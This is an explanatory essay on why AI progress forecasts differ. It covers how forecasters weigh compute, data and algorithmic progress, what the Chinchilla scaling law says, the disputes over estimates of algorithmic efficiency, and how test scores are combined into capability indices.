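# Why forecasts of AI progress differ: the weight of compute, data and algorithms, how they turn into capability, and how fast each can grow

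## What a forecast from compute, data and algorithms says

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of when AI systems will reach some stated ability, such as doing all of a company's programming or all of its research. Many such forecasts are based on the same picture, in which developers make an AI system by running a learning procedure over many examples on a great many computer chips. Forecasters therefore estimate how much computing power ("compute"), how much data and how good a learning procedure ("algorithms") developers will have each year, and then what a system built from them could do.

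Current forecasts differ by decades. In summer 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave dates between mid-2027 and early 2028 for AI that can take over all coding. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates differ partly because the targets differ. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, concludes that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different dates (language models drafted the review's text and researchers checked it). The three-input model is simple enough to show where their reasoning diverges.

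### Where the scheme comes from

The name "AI triad" comes from Buchanan (2020), *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, a policy paper for officials without technical training. It summarizes the field in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long used this split, and Buchanan did not claim it was new. His contribution was to argue that it gives policymakers a workable framework. His publisher, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applied the same triad to rivalry with China in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which discusses how much attention policymakers give to data and algorithms.

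The triad of compute, data and algorithms lists the inputs to AI progress but gives no dates. Those come from an older method, extrapolating computing power. Forecasters who use this method pick an anchor, typically an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, and ask when developers will have that much available. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which Sarma and colleagues call the most influential of these models, gave a median of around 2050. However, estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and forecasters assume that matching the brain's computation would also match its ability.

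Another weakness of extrapolating compute alone is that the trend can change. CSET noted that the computing power behind record-breaking models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and judged that pace unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering. That pace is about 11.5 times a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by an average of closer to 4 times a year over the past decade. A forecaster who projected the faster rate for five years, while compute grew at the slower one, would have overestimated compute by a factor of about 200.

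Later models kept compute as the main input and treated algorithms as a multiplier on it. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, called the result "effective compute". The researcher Lennart Heim discussed how to forecast AI progress from hardware in an episode from the Future of Life Institute, *Lennart Heim on the AI Triad* (2023). Forecasters have never agreed on how to include data in these models.

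### The inputs, with an example of each

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that developers use to train a model. In its 2023 *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the research institute Epoch AI put the cost of that year's largest training run at $61 million and assumed that a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 operations. Multiplying the two gives roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Compute is therefore the product of spending and operations per dollar, which can grow at different rates.

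The count covers one training run, which uses a small part of a laboratory's compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%.

Data is the text, images, tasks and practice environments that a model learns from. Buchanan's paper for CSET uses the language model GPT-3 as its example. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words for it and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. The paper's example of an algorithm is the model itself, which has around 175 billion learned parameters. Forecasters instead count a model's size under compute, because a bigger model takes more operations to train, and reserve "algorithms" for improvements in method.

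Algorithmic progress, in that narrower sense, means reaching the same performance with less compute or data. OpenAI observed that a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their simple example is how well GPT-2, a language model from 2019, performs its basic task of predicting text. Better methods reduced the training compute needed to match that performance by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

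The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on how it is measured. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed capability from the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget, and the two may not give the same rate. Prices are a poor substitute for either measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites falls of 9 to 900 times a year in the price of a fixed capability, but these also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run.

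### The measures built on the inputs

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods since a base year. It is the number of operations developers would have needed to get the same result with the base year's methods. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates its growth from three trends: each year, operations per dollar grow by a factor of about 1.5, spending by about 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10.

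A capability index combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. In its summer 2026 forecasting model, the AI Futures Project set the frontier at 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rising by 15 points a year.

A time horizon instead measures a model's ability by how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues report a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from a December 2025 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own.

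A milestone is the capability whose arrival date the forecaster is trying to predict. The AI Futures Project uses the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo guesses that it would make coding 20 times faster than without AI, compared with his estimate of 2 times faster in mid-2026.

A timeline is a forecast given as a date or a distribution over dates. Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI gave a median date of 2029 for it, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

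### The bare model

With these terms the whole forecast fits into three lines:

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

K(t) = f(E(t)), provided there is enough data

Forecast date = the first t at which K(t) ≥ K*

Here t is the year, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year, E is effective compute, K is capability on some index, and K* is the capability required for the milestone. The function f converts effective compute into capability. If f always rises, each capability level corresponds to one amount of effective compute, so we can also write the last line as E(t) ≥ E*. E* is the compute requirement, the amount of effective compute that the forecaster thinks is needed for the milestone.

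Davidson's best guess in the Open Philanthropy report was that training AI that can readily do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that increase takes four years.

Epoch AI extrapolated the same three trends while accounting for uncertainty. Its model multiplies algorithmic efficiency by dollars invested and by operations per dollar, and counts transformative AI as achievable in the first year when the product exceeds the requirement. It repeats this calculation many times, drawing new values for the growth rates and the requirement each time. Spending slows as it nears a ceiling set by the size of the world economy, and algorithmic gains slow as they near a limit of their own. The probability for a given year is the share of runs that have met the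 requirement by then, which is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The probability rises little after 2050 because a run that has not met the requirement before these limits flatten growth may not meet it for a very long time. Epoch AI warned that these outputs illustrate what a well-informed extrapolation implies and are not its researchers' considered view.

The first line is partly circular. A describes how much better the methods have become, and improvement has to be measured on something, so A has no value until the forecaster has chosen a measure for K. The AI Futures Project makes this point about its own model. It also calls the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

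### Where data goes

The second line of the model assumes that data never runs short. Forecasters relax that assumption in different ways, which gives their forecasts different shapes.

Some forecasters treat data as a cap, so that capability is the smaller of what the effective compute could deliver and what the available data can support. Data then has no influence until it runs short, after which adding more chips brings no further progress. Genewein and colleagues mention that running out of high-quality data could block progress in this way, though they think developers may get past it fairly smoothly by training on what AI systems generate when they act in simulations and in the real world.

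A forecast can also treat data as a separate input with its own effect on capability. Cunningham and colleagues do this in their fuller model, and Epoch AI's requirement rests on a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs, that has one term for model size and another for data. In such a model, a data shortage slows progress gradually, because more of the other inputs can make up for some of the missing data. The forecaster must also estimate how much extra data raises capability.

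The third option is to fold data into A, as the AI Futures Project does by assuming that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. This is the simplest option but also the most likely to hide a data shortage, because nothing in the model changes when good data becomes scarce unless the forecaster slows the growth of A. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, guesses that modelling data explicitly would make the forecast dates slightly later. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite work according to which most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, better methods would relieve the shortage by themselves.

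Including data in A also helps avoid double counting. A study that compares an old model with a new one of equal ability attributes the whole saving in compute to "algorithms", including any that came from cleaner or better-chosen data. A forecaster who uses this figure for A and then adds a separate factor for data improvement counts part of the gain twice.

### What the forecaster has to choose

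One choice a forecaster makes is how much weight to give each input. The bare model multiplies compute (C) by algorithmic efficiency (A), so ten times the compute raises capability as much as a tenfold gain in efficiency. A more general version is K = f(C^a × A^b × D^d), where K is capability, D is data and the exponents are the weights. If f leaves the product unchanged, each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage by which capability rises when that input alone rises by 1%.

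*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives evidence against treating C and A as separate. It finds that the gain from better methods depends on scale. Developers who kept expanding their training runs gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers saw progress much closer to that of hardware. If that holds, a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress, and the formula gives compute too little weight.

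Forecasters must also choose the form of f. The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. Genewein and colleagues allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in capability while effective compute grows exponentially. The choice matters a lot when the milestone is far beyond present ability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model because one of its 33 parameters, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could by itself move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project has since put most weight on a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers.

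Forecasts also differ in how fast they assume each input will grow. For algorithmic efficiency alone, *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Over three years, the lower rate multiplies effective compute by 27 and the higher one by 216,000. Assumptions about what drives the growth also matter. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in late 2025, its forecast for full coding automation moved 3 to 5 years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the shift to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before that point.

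These choices constrain one another, because every version of the model has to fit the same past data. Suppose the ECI rises 15 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a tenfold increase is worth 15 points. If it grew thirtyfold, a tenfold increase is worth only about 10. Both versions predict the same index next year if those growth rates continue, so two forecasters can disagree widely about algorithmic progress and still publish the same date. Their forecasts diverge once the growth of one input slows, because it then matters how much of the past rise each input produced.

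### What the model leaves out

A forecast from compute, data and algorithms estimates when a capability will first exist, probably inside the company that builds it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish this from deployment in widely used products and from measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. These stages can be far apart. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. Software spreads faster; ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. An economist who expects no large effect on employment before 2045 and an engineer who expects human-level AI by 2030 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

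The bare model also takes C(t) and A(t) as given, so it leaves out the possibility that more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. The shortest forecasts depend on that possibility.

A forecast from compute, data and algorithms also leaves out any decision to go slower. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates hold only if development goes as fast as technically feasible, and admits that it was unclear about this before. Cunningham and colleagues expect that political and regulatory constraints could slow deployment substantially even if the technical conditions for acceleration are met. A reader who wants to know when something will happen, rather than the earliest it could, has to account for the probability of such constraints separately.

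Some policies do fit into the formula. A legal limit on the size of training runs holds C(t) down, and a pause that also covers research slows A(t). A limit on compute alone may not stop capability from growing, because A(t) can keep growing. *The Closing Window* points out that better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a dangerous model needs, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit too.

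## Deciding how much each input matters

Forecasters usually weight compute, data and algorithms by how much each contributed to past progress. Those contributions are hard to estimate because developers improved all three at the same time. A language model from 2023 is larger than one from 2014, was trained on more text and uses better methods, and its test scores do not show which of these changes helped most. Researchers have tried to separate the effects by fitting formulas to data on past models, by rebuilding old models with one part changed, and by asking people who work in the field.

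An input's share of past progress depends on how fast it grew as well as on its weight. The bare model gives compute and efficiency equal weight, but if compute grew by a factor of a million while efficiency grew by a factor of 10,000, compute produced 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten. A forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly in future therefore can't assume that its share will stay the same, even if the estimate was right for the past.

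### Fitting a formula to past models

The earliest comparisons come from other parts of computing. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulation and some kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In those areas, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Grace considered the figures optimistic, partly because problems where progress is fast attract more attention.

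For language models, the usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the score on a standard test of predicting text. They began with a scaling law that other researchers had published in 2022:

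L = L₀ + p/N^α + q/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. L₀ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset, and p, q, α and β are constants.

Ho and colleagues then allowed the same number of parameters (N) and amount of text (D) to achieve more each year. They replaced N with N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D with D × e^(h(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the publication year, Y₀ is a base year, and g and h are rates of improvement. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so compute efficiency improves at the rate g + h. These rates include any improvement over the years that model size and the amount of text do not explain, such as the effect of cleaner text. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after counting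 capital and labour.

The team compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their estimates imply that better methods cut the required compute by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, halving it about every eight months. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. By these estimates, compute produced a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute.

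Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in test scores using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that Epoch AI had applied to image recognition in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. The technique averages over the possible orders of adding improvements, because the benefit of better methods depends on whether they are added before or after the extra compute. Suppose scaling alone would cut a model's error from 100 to 40, better methods alone would cut it to 70, and both together would cut it to 28. If scaling comes first, it removes 60 points and the methods remove 12. If the methods come first, they remove 30 and scaling removes 42. The averages are 51 points for scaling and 21 for methods, or 71% and 29% of the total improvement.

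By this measure, scaling produced 60–95% of the gains in language models and algorithms produced 5–40%. The split depends heavily on which models one compares. Algorithms account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only about 5% of the improvement from a 2018 model to GPT-2 a year later. For image recognition, algorithms' share under the same technique had been 25–70%. Scaling includes larger datasets as well as larger models. From the 2012 network to GPT-3, larger models produced 49% of the improvement and larger datasets 32%, so treating the 60–95% as the share of compute alone underrates data.

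Ho and colleagues were cautious about their estimate of a 22,000-fold gain. No comparison in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Larger training runs and better methods tended to come at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects with any fit. Their preferred formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Versions without that assumption predicted the data almost as well.

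Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised the more basic problem that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally efficient. But some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. The fit overstates algorithmic progress if developers with better methods use less data, and understates it if they use more. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

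Whitfill also roughly estimated that Ho and colleagues' fit overstates the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. The estimate is based on β, which governs how much additional text helps and is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but near 0.04 in the fit. Because the rate compounds, a correction that large would shrink a total gain of 22,000-fold to about threefold. Whitfill acknowledges that the two values of β may differ for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset. But Anson Ho accepted in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI that Whitfill's criticism was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though he still thinks progress has been fast.

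### Rebuilding old models with one part changed

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because researchers choose which methods to combine with how much compute. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team at MIT trained small versions of the transformer, the design that almost all current language models use. They changed one component at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

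The team also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. With all the tested improvements combined, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. Multiplying the savings from each improvement would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and a forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will get too high a total. The experiments left out better datasets, better ways of splitting text into units, and "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each word. Adding published estimates for these brings the total to a factor of about 76. Ho and colleagues' figure is nearly 300 times larger.

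*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a similar result from a team at the University of Chicago. On a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, three widely used improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5.

To look for the missing gains, the MIT team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. According to their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in compute cuts an LSTM's loss by about 14% and a transformer's by about 19%, excluding the part of the loss that no model can remove. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. It rose from a factor of about 8 to 29 in the team's runs, and they extrapolate it to 77 at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. The gains from refinements to the transformer since 2017 grew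 almost not at all with scale.

The other gain that grows with scale came from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. The MIT team calculates that this change produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Multiplying that by the gain from the transformer and a factor of 2.6 from everything else gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of the total.

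That total rests on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 figure assumes a budget more than 100,000 times larger. The total would fall to 485 if the difference between the two scaling exponents were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. Other discussions of the same experiments quote totals above 20,000. Those totals are extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2025 and apparently come from an earlier version of the paper.

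The scale-dependent part may also be larger than the MIT team found, because they treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies that both find that the gain grows with compute, though they disagree on its size. One estimates a factor of 7 for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and the other estimates a factor of 20 for a run of 10^20 FLOP.

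### Where compute ends and algorithms begin

Suppose researchers had invented the transformer in 2017 and discovered nothing since. As developers built larger models each year, the transformer would have saved a larger share of the compute that an LSTM needed. A fit with a yearly efficiency term would show steady algorithmic progress, even though only the size of the training runs had changed.

Forethought calculates from the earlier, larger estimates that better methods were worth a factor of about 21,400 by 2025, given the growth in compute that actually happened. If developers had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the same methods would have been worth a factor of 155. Counted in factors of ten, about half of the gain needed the growth in compute. There is no correct way to divide that half between compute and methods, because the transformer and the additional compute each increased the benefit of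 the other.

The measured rate also depends on the starting point. When the MIT team compare increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with LSTMs, the efficiency gain grows by 63% a year. When they compare the same models with ordinary transformers, assuming a constant twofold advantage, the growth is zero. Anson Ho described a related ambiguity in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). Progress between 2020 and 2024 can be measured by how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or by how much less 2024 methods would need to match a 2020 model. If gains grow with scale, the first figure is larger, because it compares the methods at a higher level of performance.

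Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the usual formula, capability as algorithms multiplied by compute, has the wrong form. They give an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute, and further improvements add nothing until compute increases. The truth is probably between the two formulas, since some improvements help at every scale.

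Compute may matter for finding algorithmic improvements as well as for using them. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique from 2019 that reduces how much memory a model needs. Researchers first tested it on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that work in small tests but fail in large ones.

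Tom Davidson argues that researchers don't need the largest runs to improve algorithms, because they can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also argues that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few runs take place at the frontier. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers could use a few years ago. Davidson's point still weakens the case that algorithmic progress depends on the size of the largest run, but it leaves open how much that progress depends on the total compute available for experiments.

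### What AI researchers think

Instead of measuring the inputs, one can ask AI researchers how much each has mattered. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been if the past decade had brought only half as much of one input. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on larger and more available datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

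On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. But the averages were fairly close together, and opinions about each input varied widely. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also received surprisingly many answers of 0% and 100%, and suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question.

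These answers fit the statistical estimates better than they first appear. On Ho and colleagues' totals, halving the growth in compute, counted in factors of ten, would have removed 29% of the growth in effective compute, and halving algorithmic progress would have removed 21%. Those losses are also fairly close, even though compute gets almost two-thirds of the credit in the same totals.

However, a forecaster cannot turn the survey answers directly into weights. The inputs overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and chips. Cheaper computing accounts for less than a third of the growth in compute at the rates Genewein and colleagues use. The survey also predates reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

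### Why data is the hardest input to weigh

Grace and colleagues could ask about data separately because they were asking for opinions. Studies of past models usually count a larger dataset as scaling, because training on more text takes more operations, and include the gain from a better dataset in algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues say their approach cannot distinguish better text from methods that learn more from the same text. In their breakdown of the progress from the 2012 network to GPT-3, about 17% comes from using data more efficiently and only 2% from using parameters more efficiently. Ho has since called this weak evidence that data quality mattered a great deal, because small changes in the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

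His 2026 post compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train both, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Something other than compute improved, but the scores alone cannot show how much of the difference came from the training text and how much from the methods. Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress". Beren Millidge likewise argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain.

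Training on the output of stronger models also makes it harder to tell how much each input matters. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. Researchers normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so the smaller one appears to be more than 30 times as efficient. The same can happen when developers use a strong model to write practice problems or explanations for a weaker one.

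Whether this is an error depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Distillation lets a company that is behind catch up with little compute, but it can't take the leading company beyond the level of existing models, because there is no stronger model to copy. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. That is a reasonable measure of catching up, but forecasting when a system will first reach a milestone requires a measure of progress at the frontier.

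The problem remains even when estimates agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three sources implying halving times of six to eight months each describe something different. One concerns the falling cost of running models, and the essay attributes most of that fall to distillation. But Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. Distillation can inflate an estimate, but it does not seem to explain all of the gains.

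### The cases for each input as the main driver

The case for compute rests on both statistical and experimental results. Ho and colleagues attributed the larger share of progress to scaling, and the MIT experiments suggest that much of the rest also depended on growing training runs. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total gain from better methods to advances that work well only with a lot of compute. One reply is that the gains from compute depended just as much on better methods. The MIT team extrapolates that a developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed thousands of times more compute to get the same result. Ho also objects that AI systems improved considerably in the year before his post without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

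The most direct evidence on data comes from an experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a publicly documented way of building and training a model. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 design with 2025 text, or the reverse. Because loss on different datasets is not comparable, they judged the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, the newer datasets reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

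As in the MIT experiments, the two gains do not simply multiply. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44. A forecaster who wants separate terms for data and algorithms should fit them to the joint figure.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Their runs were tiny by the standards of the leading companies, and a small model benefits more from careful selection of text because it can absorb less. Large models may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean dataset. Forethought cites a paper that goes further, claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter the text at all. If that is right, the experiment overstates the value of data at the frontier. The datasets were also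 mostly selections from the same archive of web pages, so they show the benefit of choosing better from a fixed stock of text. They provide little evidence about text that models write or material from paid experts.

Company spending provides evidence about the value of data at the scale the experiments don't cover. Ho points out that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and practice environments. Companies would be unlikely to pay that much if data made little difference. However, their spending reflects what they expect the next dataset to be worth, not the share of past progress that came from data.

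The case for algorithms starts from a weakness in all these measurements, which is that compute efficiency ignores methods whose main benefit is to make a large training run possible. Patel and Han note that as models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and that much research on model design has gone into preventing this. A study of small models records almost none of that benefit. An accounting based on compute may even credit scaling for the results of a larger run that would have failed without the new methods.

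Supporters of this view can also point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers had limited access to advanced chips. Josephson reports that its final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million hours on more powerful chips. He attributes the difference to better methods. But he notes that the most important of these methods work best at large scale, so a developer with very little compute would have gained less from them.

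Reasoning models are the strongest recent example. Ho and colleagues estimate that early versions improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute. Developers produced them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Millidge agrees that this is a real algorithmic advance and thinks such advances have lately begun to contribute more, but he considers it partly an advance in data. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, and models reached that point through better and larger-scale training on text. For the same reason, Forethought suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning grow with compute, though it finds no conclusive evidence. Developers publish too little about the compute they use at this stage for outsiders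 to estimate a trend, so forecasters have to divide the credit for the most recent progress largely by judgement.

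## Deciding how inputs turn into capability

A forecaster's weights for compute, data and algorithms give an amount of effective compute for each year. To get a date, the forecaster also needs the bare model's function f, which converts effective compute into capability. In practice, f stands for a chain of three conversions. More compute and data lower a model's error in predicting text, lower error goes with higher test scores, and higher scores should mean that the model can do more real work. Researchers have measured the first conversion fairly precisely but know much less about the last, even though forecasters define most milestones by real work.

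### From compute and data to prediction error

The usual formula for the first conversion comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. The training text ranged from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then fitted a formula to the results:

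L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Ho and colleagues started from the same formula, with other letters for the constants. L is again the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text, here counted in tokens. E is the irreducible error, which would remain even for a perfect predictor because most sentences could continue in more than one way. A and B are constants that set the size of the other two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast those terms shrink as N and D grow. So A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training. (E and A have nothing to do here with effective compute and algorithmic efficiency, for which the bare model uses the same letters.)

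*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. At about 6 × N × D operations, that took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a developer has ten times as much compute, and then a hundred times, and always splits the increase evenly between size and text:

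| Training compute | Size term | Data term | Error above E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| 10 times as much | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.175 |
| 100 times as much | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 |

If E is about 1.7, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss from 1.95 to 1.87, a drop of less than 4%. The next one lowers it by less than 3%. Halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about a hundred times the compute.

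These reductions are larger than they look, because loss is measured on a logarithmic scale. A fall of 0.072 per token makes a typical passage of 100 tokens about 1,300 times more probable under the model. The next step is to determine whether that amounts to a large gain in ability.

The first link can fail if text runs short. If the developer in the example spent the whole tenfold increase on a larger model and kept the text fixed, the error above E would fall only to 0.201, and no model of any size could get it below 0.163. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of text to model size stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal. A forecast of a hundred times more compute therefore implies about ten times more text. The formula also assumes that every token is new, because the training runs used to fit it never ran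 out of new text.

Extrapolation is another weakness of the formula, which was one of three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used to estimate the best model size. For the compute DeepMind had used on an earlier model, Gopher, the formula gave a best size of 40 billion parameters, but the team chose 70 billion for Chinchilla. Gopher's compute was roughly 200 times the largest fixed budget in the experiments. Since the methods already differ that much at Gopher's scale, a forecaster should not expect the formula to be precise at a million times Gopher's compute.

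The formula also describes only how well a model predicts text. Developers often train a smaller model for longer so that it is cheaper to run, even though this gives a higher loss than they could get. The formula also has no term for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent improvement in mathematics and coding.

### From prediction error to a capability index

A given drop in loss does not produce a fixed gain in test scores. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) states that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher on tests as well as loss. Chinchilla, trained with the same compute as Gopher, scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, which was more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher's score.

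Most forecasters skip the loss and extrapolate test scores directly. But a single test is informative only for a short time. Models score close to zero while it is too hard for them, improve quickly for a year or two and then get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to join many tests into one scale, using the formula

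s = σ(a × (c − d))

Here s is a model's score on a benchmark, c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one three units above it scores 95%.

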